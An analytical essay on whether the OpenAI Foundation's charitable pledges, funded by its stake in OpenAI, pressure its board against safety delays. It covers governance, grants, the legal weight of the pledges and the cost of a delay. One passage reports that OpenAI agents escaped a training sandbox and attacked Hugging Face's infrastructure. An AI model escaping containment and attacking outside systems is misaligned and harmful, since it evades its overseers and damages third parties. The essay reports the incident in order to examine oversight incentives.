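# Do the OpenAI Foundation's Giving Pledges Create Pressure Against Slowing OpenAI?

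## The foundation, the company and the argument about delay

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that makes ChatGPT. It appoints the company's directors and oversees its safety work. It has also pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and for what it calls AI resilience, meaning technical work to reduce the risks of AI. Nearly all of its wealth is stock in the company. The board that may one day have to hold back a new model therefore also runs a giving programme whose funds depend on how well the company does.

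The Foundation and the company share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. That mission may sometimes require a safety delay, which is a pause, postponement or restriction of a model's development or release to reduce risk. But a delay can also reduce the company's revenue and let competitors get ahead. The question is whether the promise to give money away makes the Foundation's directors less willing to accept a delay, or gives them a respectable reason to refuse one.

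### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, managed by the nonprofit, to finance larger research. Investors' returns had a fixed cap, and any profit above it would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's ordinary stake was about 2%, according to 2023 press reports cited in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee who had opposed the original restructuring plan wrote the statement, which also records little philanthropy in those years. A modest fall in the company's value would have had little effect on the nonprofit's planned spending, so the tension between giving and caution dates mostly from 2025.

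The nonprofit's board used its power over management once, in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review blamed a breakdown in trust and found that safety concerns had not prompted the decision. Every later director knows how the dismissal ended, but the episode is weak evidence about delay itself.

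In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The business would be run by a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit. The nonprofit would hire its own staff and fund work in health care, education and science, with no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder. The argument about delay would hardly arise under that plan, because the nonprofit would have no power to stop a model and so could not be tempted to let one through.

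The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, pressed for a different arrangement, and in May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan and agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists among the attorney general's aims keeping the nonprofit in charge and getting it a fair financial deal. The regulators achieved both aims. Press reports in January 2025 had put the nonprofit's prospective share at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, and it ended with 26%. However, *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, urged the two officials to reject a version that would have given the nonprofit $100 billion, and argued that the whole organization had plainly been functioning as a for-profit since at least November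 2023.

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. California and Delaware agreed not to oppose it in return for twenty conditions, which the California Attorney General (2025) set out in a memorandum of understanding and Delaware in a statement of no objection. These conditions are the main source of the Foundation's current powers over safety.

### Who owns the company and who can stop it

The Foundation holds ordinary shares, which made up about 26% of the company at closing. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. They all own the same kind of stock, so the Foundation's stake rises and falls in value with Microsoft's.

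The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold. OpenAI says the price will be tested at the end of fifteen years, and the Foundation will receive more shares the further the price is above that threshold. When the restructuring closed, the company had not disclosed how many shares that might be. It says the stake and the warrant together position the Foundation to be the largest single long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success.

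Control is separate from ownership. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, holds the power that matters most for delay. It reviews how the company develops and releases models and can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Stokel-Walker explains that ordinarily an internal company group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to release it, though the committee can step in. Not For Private Gain adds that a September 2024 board document, which OpenAI has not published, apparently describes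 the committee's powers more fully.

Nearly the same people sit on both boards. The Foundation's board has eleven members, and nine of them are also directors of the company:

- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive
- Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman
- David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial group BNY, whose appointment to both boards the OpenAI Foundation announced in July 2026

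D'Angelo, who also serves on the safety committee, is the only director left from the board that dismissed Altman, as Inside Philanthropy notes. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) links the appointments of Vélez and Vince to a possible stock-market listing in 2027.

The two remaining members serve only on the Foundation's board and attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers. One is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The attorney-general conditions required a second such director within a year of the closing, by late October 2026. The Foundation met the deadline on 9 September by appointing Paul Christiano, who also joined the safety committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has since tested advanced models for the US government. OpenAI had earlier described a Foundation director moving off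 the company's board, but the Foundation instead recruited a newcomer and nobody gave up a company seat, so the overlap has gone from seven of eight directors at closing to nine of eleven.

In the *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, opponents of the restructuring concluded that the Foundation had met the minimum requirement for nonprofit control but not its intent. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the settlement is much stronger than the earlier proposals, but told Stokel-Walker that for directors with seats on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

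Keeping Kolter and Christiano off the company's board deals with that worry, because neither owes anything to the company's investors. It does much less about the worry over grants, since both men are directors of the foundation, which made the pledges and will have less to give if its stake shrinks. The rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions may or may not remove this second worry, depending on whether the grants are part of the mission.

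### The argument in five steps

The closest published version of the argument concerns the warrant. Not For Private Gain warned that rewarding the nonprofit for a tenfold rise gives it a reason to favour speed where caution might serve the public better, and that this might bias the safety committee's judgement on releases. The group was worried about incentives and cited no decision that the warrant had affected. Unlike a warrant, a pledge also involves people outside the boardroom who have heard a figure and expect the money.

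1. A pledge raises expectations. Once the Foundation has named a sum and a cause, researchers and patients' groups can plan around the money and complain if it fails to arrive. How firm those expectations are depends on how much of the pledge has become grants to named recipients, so the record of pledges and payments bears on this step, as do studies of whether people feel bound by public promises.

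2. Grants depend on the share value. The Foundation has little else to pay them from. Taylor offered the connection as a merit of the restructuring: in a post that Fortune quoted in October 2025, he said that the company's success would make the nonprofit's equity worth more, and that the equity would fund its philanthropy. The arithmetic of the stake shows how tight the connection is, and other charities that depend on one company's shares show what happens when the price falls.

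3. A safety delay lowers the share value. Revenue comes later, customers may go to a competitor, and investors may read the delay as a sign of trouble. The effect could be large or trivial, and only an estimate with explicit assumptions about the length of the delay can say which. A listing would matter here, because it would put a price on the stake every trading day.

4. Directors feel the loss, or cite it. These are different things. One director may sincerely count the grants that the Foundation could have made had the stake kept its value, its forgone charitable value, as a harm to sick people. Another may want the release for commercial reasons and mention cures because it sounds better. Statements by OpenAI's leaders can show whether anybody has talked this way, the governing documents determine whether a director may, and research on gifts helps with the sincere version.

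5. The loss changes the decision. A director can regret the lost grants and still vote to wait. What OpenAI did when safety and speed conflicted is the most direct evidence, and the conduct of other charity boards, when the interests of their company and their mission pulled apart, is the next best.

The argument needs all of these steps, but some are better supported than others. Nobody seriously disputes that the grants depend on the shares, and Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, again attributed the Foundation's access to "significant resources" to the restructuring. It is far harder to establish what directors feel and whether it affects their votes, because their deliberations are private. Aprill complains that the law requires AI companies in general to publish little about how they govern themselves.

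### The case that the pledges make little difference

The Foundation's shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The $25 billion pledge is about 15% of that, so the holding could lose five-sixths of its value and still exceed the pledge. A delay of a few months would have to do extraordinary damage to put the pledged money out of reach, so a director concerned only with keeping the pledge has no strong reason to resist one.

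One could reply that the OpenAI Foundation calls the $25 billion an "initial" commitment, which invites people to expect more, so any fall in the share price would reduce future grants. But if directors feel pressure because of everything the stake might one day pay for, that pressure comes from the stake rather than the pledge, and it would exist even if the Foundation had never announced a figure.

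Part of the money is also meant for safety, through an AI resilience programme that is supposed to fund technical ways of reducing AI's risks. Directors who take the programme seriously would undermine that goal by approving a dangerous model. Not For Private Gain welcomed the programme but saw a conflict in it, because the Foundation might avoid research that exposes risks in OpenAI's own models and so creates commercial costs.

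Accidents could also reduce the value of the foundation's stake. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a training sandbox and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI about its safety incidents and safeguards. A worse accident could do the stake more harm than any delay, so a long-term owner should want caution for financial reasons alone. The terms of the warrant strengthen this point, if OpenAI's description of them is complete. Its price test comes after fifteen years, which leaves ample time to make up for a few lost months but much less chance of recovering from a catastrophe.

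This is probably the best rival argument, but it assumes that directors give equal weight to the financial cost of a delay and the damage from an accident. The cost of a delay is immediate and visible, while an accident is only a possibility, and much of the damage may fall on people who own no shares. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he sees a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. If he is right, the financial reasons for caution have not been enough so far. His appointment still supports the rival argument, because directors bent on avoiding delay would have been unlikely to give him a seat on the committee that can impose one.

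A last objection is that OpenAI is under pressure to move fast, but the pledges have little to do with it. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, a conventional corporation, with OpenAI and with Anthropic, a public benefit corporation that has a trust to guard its mission, and concludes that all of them settle conflicts in favour of financial interest. Google needs no charitable pledge to behave that way. OpenAI's directors also have private interests. The *OpenAI Report Card* reports that Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI, and that D'Angelo holds equity in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the settlement with the attorneys general.

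A rushed release would not by itself support the five-step argument, because investors, competitors and private holdings could each explain it. The evidence has to show that the grants themselves had an effect. Examples would be a director citing them in a discussion of whether to wait, or a charity elsewhere protecting its company to maintain its giving.

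## What has been pledged and what has been paid

A safety delay can disappoint only people who are counting on the Foundation's money. Who those people are, and how safely they can count on it, depends on what the Foundation has promised, how it worded those promises, and how much it has paid. Its pledges grew from $50 million to $25 billion between July and October 2025. Payments have grown much more slowly, and in 2025 nearly all of them went to small community groups.

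### The promises in order

In July 2025 an advisory commission that OpenAI had convened published a report calling for immediate help to frontline groups. The next day OpenAI launched "an initial $50 million fund" for nonprofit and community organisations, which it presented in *A $50 million fund to build with communities* as its response to that call. Applications opened on 8 September. In *A People-First AI Fund* (2025), OpenAI offered unrestricted grants to American public charities with annual budgets below $10 million, and preferably above $500,000, and said it would distribute them "by year's end". This is the easiest of the promises to check because it specified an amount, a class of recipients and a date.

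Three days later, Taylor (2025) described a possible source of much larger sums. In *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, he wrote that the nonprofit would control the new company and also "share directly in its success" through a stake worth more than $100 billion.

The $25 billion pledge followed on 28 October, the day the restructuring closed. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone*: "The more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more the non-profit's equity stake ...". The nonprofit would use that stake to pay for its philanthropy. In the next paragraph, he wrote that the Foundation "will initially focus on a $25B commitment across two areas". The first was health, starting with open datasets and funding for scientists. The second was technical work on AI resilience, which he compared with the security industry that grew up around the internet.

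Taylor did not say how directors should treat this connection when deciding whether to release a model. His words show that he sees the link between share value and grants, but they aren't evidence that he would let it influence a safety decision.

Taylor named no recipients, annual amount or end date. In December, an Associated Press report in Newsday noted that the Foundation had not said how quickly it would grant the money. The closest thing to a timetable since then is a footnote in *Resilience in the age of AI* by Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the resilience programme. The footnote places the $25 billion "in the years ahead".

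The OpenAI Foundation acted faster on its smaller pledge. In December 2025 it awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organisations. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports nearly 3,000 applicants and announces the remaining $9.5 million and a second fund of $50 million for 2026.

On 24 March 2026 Taylor wrote that over the next year "the Foundation expects to invest at least $1 billion" in life sciences, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience and community programmes. Only part of this counts towards the $25 billion, which covers only curing diseases and AI resilience. The planned spending is still far more than the $7.6 million the Foundation granted in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*.

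The Foundation has presented this billion as a forecast, a commitment and a goal, which are different things to anyone planning a laboratory budget. Taylor "expects" to invest it, the community-fund update calls it a "broader commitment", and a later Foundation recruitment notice refers to "our goal".

Taylor's March update also named the people who would spend the money. Zaremba took charge of AI resilience, and Jacob Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at the funder Coefficient Giving, took charge of life sciences. AP (2026) noted that Coefficient Giving is a major backer of effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways of doing good, which has sometimes clashed with OpenAI over AI. Anna Makanju, formerly OpenAI's vice-president for global impact, became head of work with civil society. Robert Kaiden became chief financial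 officer, and Jeff Arnold, an early OpenAI employee, became director of operations. Three of the five came from OpenAI. The Foundation has since advertised more than twenty other jobs, including a head of grant operations.

These appointments give the Foundation staff whose programmes would shrink if its stake lost value, and who could tell the board which grants would be cut. These staff do not vote on model releases, though, and Zaremba's job includes funding research that might support a delay.

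### What the tax filing adds

The Foundation granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, according to its tax filing, which the New York Times reported on at the start of December 2026. That is almost exactly the size of the community fund's first round, so the Foundation seems to have granted little or nothing towards the $25 billion pledge that year. This is unsurprising, because it announced the pledge with only two months of the year left and had no programme heads.

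The figures for 2026 are less certain. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of the Times story, reports $1 billion in grant commitments approved over the previous eight months, with several hundred million dollars already paid. 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, another Chinese report from the same afternoon, gives the same numbers and attributes them to the filing. A return for 2025 would not normally cover grants made in 2026, so the eight-month figures more likely came from the Foundation. Both reports also appear to be based on the same story, so their agreement adds little evidence.

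The Foundation's announcements do not state either total. Its recruitment notice says only that it is "well on our way" to the billion. As a rough check, the programmes it announced between April and October 2026 add up to about $540 million: more than $100 million for Alzheimer's research, more than $130 million for AI resilience, $250 million for economic programmes and about $60 million for community groups. Either the remaining $460 million went to grants that it announced elsewhere or not at all, or the reported total includes money set aside for programmes without named recipients. A billion dollars in approvals is plausible but rests on secondhand reports, and "several hundred million" paid is too imprecise to use in calculations.

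On this evidence, the Foundation has a fair record of keeping its smaller promises. It awarded all of the first $50 million within about a year. Whether it has met the March target depends on what "invest" means. It has apparently approved the full billion, but if Taylor meant money paid out, it has not yet paid it all and has until late March 2027 to do so. At $1 billion every eight months, the Foundation would need almost seventeen years to commit the $25 billion, and longer in practice because the money for jobs and community groups doesn't count toward that pledge.

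### What the promises are worth in law

OpenAI uses "commitment" for everything from the $25 billion to a grant for a named laboratory, but the law treats these promises differently. In the United States, promising a gift in public does not by itself bind the giver. Courts usually look for something given in return, or for proof that the recipient relied on the promise and would be harmed if it were broken.

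Pledges to charities are somewhat easier to enforce. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, a charitable pledge is binding without proof that the charity relied on it. Iowa's supreme court adopted that rule in 1974, when it enforced a telephone company's written pledge to a college. Massachusetts's highest court went the other way in *Congregation Kadimah Toras-Moshe v. DeLeo* (1989). A dying man had promised his synagogue $25,000, and the synagogue had budgeted the money to turn a storage room into a library. The court held that including the gift in a budget was not enough to make the promise binding.

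In both cases the donor had at least promised a definite sum to one particular charity. The Foundation's $25 billion pledge was not made to any one charity. A scientist who chose a career in Alzheimer's research because of it would have a weaker claim than the Massachusetts synagogue, since the Foundation never promised the scientist anything. The $1 billion pledged in March has a deadline but no named recipient. Even the $250 million for economic programmes gives no outsider a claim, because the Foundation announced it for "grants, partnerships, and direct work" and may spend some of the money itself.

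That leaves the state attorneys general, who can go to court when a charity's directors misuse its assets. They would have an obvious case if the Foundation spent charitable funds on something else. A case over slow giving would be much harder, because directors have wide discretion over the timing of grants and the Foundation has set no deadline for the $25 billion. Members of the public generally cannot sue a charity for spending too little or too late.

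A signed grant agreement is much firmer. It names a recipient and a sum, and usually a purpose and a payment schedule. If the recipient has met its conditions and the Foundation withholds an instalment, the recipient can sue for it. Many agreements let a funder stop paying if the work goes badly. The Foundation's announcements do not reveal whether its agreements would also let it cut payments if its shares lost value. A grant that the board has approved but nobody has signed is in between. American accounting rules make a similar distinction. A charity records an unconditional promise to a named recipient as an expense when it makes the promise, but does not record a general intention to give.

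Hardly anyone who might object to a smaller programme could therefore take the Foundation to court. Patients' groups, unsuccessful applicants and researchers hoping for a first grant can only complain, as can outside critics in publications such as the *OpenAI Report Card*. Complaints can still matter. The attorneys general have already forced OpenAI to abandon one plan for its nonprofit, and directors may dislike being accused of breaking faith with sick people even if no court would hear the case. Any pressure that the $25 billion puts on the board comes from concerns about reputation and conscience.

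### Who is waiting for the money

The announced grants differ greatly in how much their recipients have riding on the next payment.

| Purpose | Sum announced | Recipients | Stage when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community groups, 2025 fund | $50 million | 208 nonprofits, then a smaller group working mainly on health | Final awards |
| Community groups, 2026 fund | $50 million | 163 nonprofits | Final awards |
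| Alzheimer's disease | Over $100 million | Six research institutions | Grants close to completion |
| AI resilience | Over $130 million | No list at the time | Grants close to completion |
| Jobs and economic security | $250 million | None yet | Programme budget |

The community groups are by far the most numerous recipients and probably the least dependent. The 208 grants of December 2025 averaged about $195,000, which is nearly two-fifths of a year's spending for a charity with a budget of $500,000 and 2% for one near the $10 million budget ceiling. But the 2025 recipients already have their money, and according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), only a small number of them received another grant in the 2026 round, which paid for legal and welfare advice, arts organisations and local news. If OpenAI postponed a model, a legal-aid office in California or a jazz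 workshop in Nashville would lose nothing it has been promised, though it might lose the chance to apply again.

The second wave of the 2025 fund included a few organisations with larger plans. Dollar For, which helps patients apply to have hospital bills forgiven, wants to raise the medical debt it has eliminated from $150 million to $1 billion. Every Cure uses AI to score about 3,000 approved drugs against some 18,500 diseases and hopes to double the number it can evaluate. Groups like these are more likely to use a grant to expand and then need another to keep going.

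Alzheimer's research involves much heavier dependence. Trefethen, in *AI for Alzheimer's*, announced grants averaging more than $16 million per institution and said that more would follow "throughout 2026 and beyond". The programme has five parts:

- a map of the disease's causes, built with researchers such as those at the Arc Institute, who expose laboratory-grown brain tissue to different risk factors and use the results to train AI models
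- new drugs, designed with the help of AI at places such as the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design and then tested in cells and animals
- open datasets on how drugs act and how the disease progresses
- blood tests and other biological markers, with collaborators such as the University of California, San Francisco
- trials of cheap existing treatments, including a form of lithium and an off-patent shingles vaccine

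Several of these projects depend on repeated rounds of work. At the Arc Institute, each round of experiments improves the model that chooses the next, so a laboratory that lost its funding after the second round would have spent a good deal of money on an unfinished map. Trefethen points out that drug companies have little reason to pay for trials of existing treatments, because nobody can earn much from a medicine without a patent. If the Foundation withdrew, these researchers might struggle to find another funder. A director might have them in mind when weighing the harm a delay would do.

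One resilience grant carries a similar risk. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, received $17.2 million to expand a monitoring system meant to detect new pathogens before they spread widely. The system is only useful while it is running, so SecureBio will need more money from the Foundation or another funder once the grant runs out.

When Siddarth and Zaremba announced the $250 million economic programme in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, nobody outside depended on the money yet. They invited proposals on measuring AI's effects on work, supporting people who lose jobs and sharing the gains more widely, and promised the first initiatives later in 2026. People preparing proposals may expect funding, but they have not been promised any.

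If the reports of $1 billion approved and several hundred million paid are right, recipients are still waiting for a large sum, possibly more than half of the total. The Foundation has not published payment schedules that would show exactly which recipients are waiting. They are most likely the research institutions and larger resilience projects, whose work takes years, rather than the community groups, which received small unrestricted sums.

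### How much of the giving is for safety

Some of the Foundation's grants might make a delay more likely. Zaremba divides AI resilience into four areas: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, making AI models safe, and studying AI's effects on young people. The $130 million he announced is about 24% of the roughly $540 million in published programmes and 13% of the $1 billion in reported approvals, but he gave no breakdown by area. Model safety therefore received at most 13% of the billion from that round, and very probably much less, although later grants may have raised its share.

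Of the four areas, only model safety deals directly with whether a system is fit to release. The Foundation says it will support independent testing, stronger industry standards and research into detecting problems early. An evaluator funded this way might find a fault that leads the Safety and Security Committee to hold a model back. Work on pandemics and cyberattacks is also valuable, but it prepares society for dangerous AI without requiring anyone to delay a release. A director could even argue for going ahead because the defences are improving.

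Zaremba's essay suggests that the balance has moved in that direction. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and that he and his colleagues now see this as only part of what is needed. He still calls alignment central to the programme. But the budget, once meant at least in principle for one area, now covers four, and the Foundation has published nothing that shows what share goes to model safety.

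The Foundation's safety grants and health grants come from the same stake, which makes it harder for the safety grants to offset the pressure from the health grants. If a delay reduced the value of the shares, the Foundation would have less for independent testing as well as for Alzheimer's disease, so even a director who cared only about AI safety would face a loss. Other safety funders may be almost as exposed to the same risk. Redwood Research, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, relies on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of safety funding, some $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies' stock-market listings.

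Recipients may also have to judge the company that made their grants possible. SecureBio tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risks, while a different part of the organisation runs the monitoring system that the Foundation is funding. SecureBio says it made clear that the grant would not influence what it says about any firm's models, and that the Foundation agreed. A funder trying to silence a tester would probably not have accepted that condition, though critics who think such grants buy goodwill will want more than an assurance.

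The directors barely appear in these documents. Apart from Taylor's posts, programme staff wrote most of the announcements, and neither Taylor's March update nor the later programme essays link a grant to the timing of a model release. While the Foundation was reportedly approving its first billion dollars, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Christiano joined the safety committee. The board could have discussed grants and safety together, but the published record does not show whether it did.

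## How shares become grants, and what a delay would cost

The OpenAI Foundation had net assets of about $14 million at the end of 2024, according to its tax return, *2024 IRS990 OpenAI*. It gave away $41 million in 2025 and reportedly several hundred million more in 2026. A laboratory cannot pay its staff in unlisted shares, so the Foundation must have found cash somewhere, but neither its announcements nor IT之家's account of the payments identifies the source. The source matters to the argument about delay because a shareholder who has to sell next month cares far more about next month's price than one who can wait ten years.

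### Five ways to raise cash

The simplest way to turn shares into grant money is to sell some privately to other investors, usually large funds, which a big shareholder can do before a stock-market listing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Thrive Capital’s first investor letter*, reported in August that Thrive, a venture capital firm whose results depend heavily on OpenAI, was selling part of its holding.

The company can also buy back its own shares. In August 2026 it spent about $7 billion on shares from current and former employees, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*, which cites Bloomberg. Newsquawk's *OpenAI reportedly buys back USD 7bln of employee shares* explains that a buyback uses the company's existing or newly raised money, whereas a sale to outsiders costs the company nothing.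 A buyback from the Foundation would be awkward because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would be on both sides of the deal, and all the money would come from the company's budget for chips and staff.

A dividend would pay cash to every shareholder and leave the Foundation's stake intact, but OpenAI has no profits to distribute. In *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, Dina (2026) described the company's losses as widening.

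Borrowing against its shares would let the Foundation spend now without selling them. Lenders who accept shares as security usually demand more shares, or sell the ones pledged, if the price falls far enough, so a loan would give directors a new reason to fear a fall. The credit facility of about $4.7 billion that OpenAI (2026) announced in March belongs to the company and is unrelated to grants.

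After a listing, the Foundation could sell shares on the open market, though early shareholders normally agree to wait about six months. US securities rules then let a controlling shareholder sell up to 1% of the company's shares or the average weekly trading volume, whichever is greater, every three months without registering the sale. At a valuation of $852 billion, 1% is about $8.5 billion, several times what the Foundation now gives in a year.

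The Foundation has not announced using any of these routes. It does not appear to have joined either of the large employee share sales. In October 2025, some weeks before the Foundation received its present shares, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a $500 billion valuation. CTech mentions only employees as sellers in the second sale, the 2026 buyback. The company may have donated the cash for the recent grants, or the Foundation may have sold shares without announcing it. The Foundation's 2026 tax return, which should appear by late 2027, should show where the cash came from.

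No law requires the OpenAI Foundation to make grants quickly. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) explains that the Foundation is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the rule that American private foundations pay out about 5% of their assets a year. On the Foundation's shares, that would be some $7 billion. At its recent pace of approving about $1.5 billion in grants a year, the Foundation would need to sell only about 1% of its shares annually, so it has little reason to worry about the share price in any particular quarter.

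### Where the listing stands

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, which lets the regulator review its papers before the public sees them. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. In September Altman ruled out 2026. He told Fortune that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public", given everything happening with safety (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). In November the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By 1 December the expected date was the first half of that year (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

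If Altman's explanation is right, OpenAI put off money for the sake of safety, but it was also having trouble with investors. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that in September investors were offering to value the company at about $1.2 trillion, when it wanted about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but has since lowered its target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because demand fell short. EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not publicly confirmed the round. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) put the amount raised so far at about $11 billion.

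The company also has its own financial reason to go public, worth more than the whole pledge. In February, OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). If directors resist a delay in the months before a listing, Amazon's investment would explain their resistance at least as well as the grants would.

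### What the stake is worth

On 31 December 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to the tax filing that the New York Times obtained. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which reproduces part of the Times story, says the 26% stake excludes the rights, which are presumably the warrant. If the $140.2 billion in shares was 26% of OpenAI, the company was worth about $539 billion.

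The company's value rose sharply in March 2026, when it completed a funding round with $122 billion in commitments at a valuation of $852 billion. That valuation includes the new money, so the existing business was worth $730 billion. New investors receive new shares, which means that the Foundation keeps the same number but owns a smaller fraction of the total:

- before the round, 26% of $730 billion, or about $190 billion
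- after it, 22.3% of $852 billion, or again about $190 billion

Dilution therefore reduces the Foundation's percentage stake without making it poorer, as long as the new investors pay a fair price. According to OpenAI, funding rounds also diluted Microsoft's share, from 32.5% to about 27% by the October 2025 restructuring.

The company's statements fit this estimate reasonably well. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published with the February announcement of the round, valued the stake at "over $180 billion". KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI quote OpenAI lawyer Sarah Eddy telling the court that the Foundation had "roughly $200 billion in assets", a figure that may include the warrant. The best estimate for the shares alone is $180 billion to $190 billion.

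The Foundation's percentage of OpenAI is less certain than the value of its stake. According to a commentary reposted on bubbles.town, Microsoft still held about 27% on 31 March 2026, which suggests that OpenAI had not yet issued all the new shares. One reason may be that $35 billion of Amazon's investment is conditional. If some shares are still unissued, the Foundation owns somewhat more than 22.3% for now, but OpenAI has also received less cash, so the stake is worth about the same. At the hoped-for valuation of $1.25 trillion, the stake would be worth roughly $275 billion, but OpenAI has not completed a round at that price.

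The examples below use $140.2 billion, the figure the Foundation reported to the tax authorities. At $190 billion, each loss would be about a third larger.

### Two claims about lost grants

A director who opposed a delay for the sake of the grants could mean two things. The first is that the Foundation would be unable to keep its pledge. Even without counting the warrant, the pledge is 18% of the value of the Foundation's stake, so the shares could lose 82% of their value and still cover it.

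The claim is slightly stronger than this sum suggests, because the $140.2 billion is in shares, not cash. OpenAI has struggled to sell $20 billion of new shares this autumn. If the Foundation tried to sell $25 billion of its own shares in the same private market, it would probably have to accept a lower price and might not find enough buyers. But the pledge has no deadline. Selling about $1.5 billion a year would be much easier, and the company's buyback in August was more than four times that size.

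The arithmetic behind the second claim, "we could have given more", is sound. A 10% fall in the shares would cost the Foundation $14 billion that it could otherwise have granted, equal to 56% of the pledge.

How much the loss matters is harder to say. A 10% fall would remove the last grants the Foundation would have made, and at $1.5 billion a year it would take more than ninety years to spend $140.2 billion. The Alzheimer's researchers now expecting instalments would still receive them. The loss would affect people sooner if the Foundation planned to spend much faster, but it has published no such plan.

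The reasoning is also too broad. Higher salaries, a failed product and an expensive data centre all reduce the value of the stake, and therefore the Foundation's future grants. A director who raised the point only against safety measures would be using it selectively.

### The cost of a three-month delay

To put a figure on a delay, suppose that it pushes all the company's future profits back by three months and changes nothing else. Investors prefer money now to money later. If they require a return of 12% a year, a sum that arrives three months late is worth 2.8% less today:

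$140.2 billion × (1 − 1.12^−0.25) ≈ $3.9 billion

This is about 16% of the pledge. The result depends on the assumed 12% rate. At 8%, the cost would be about $2.7 billion. At 20%, which investors in riskier companies might demand, it would be about $6.2 billion.

The sum is probably too high in one respect, because people would keep paying for the existing models while a new one was held back. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. If the postponed model would have raised revenue by a fifth, a three-month delay would cost the company $2.5 billion in sales. The Foundation's 22% of that is less than $0.6 billion, even before subtracting the cost of running the model.

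The sum may also be too low, because it assumes that OpenAI later recovers everything it loses during the delay. Businesses that move to Anthropic or Google may stay there. If a three-month delay left OpenAI permanently worth 5% less, the Foundation's stake would lose $7 billion, and at 10% it would lose the $14 billion already described. The main uncertainty in the calculation is whether a delay postpones revenue or loses it to competitors, and rivals are close enough that directors can't dismiss the risk of losing it. A pause that all the leading companies joined would remove most of that risk.

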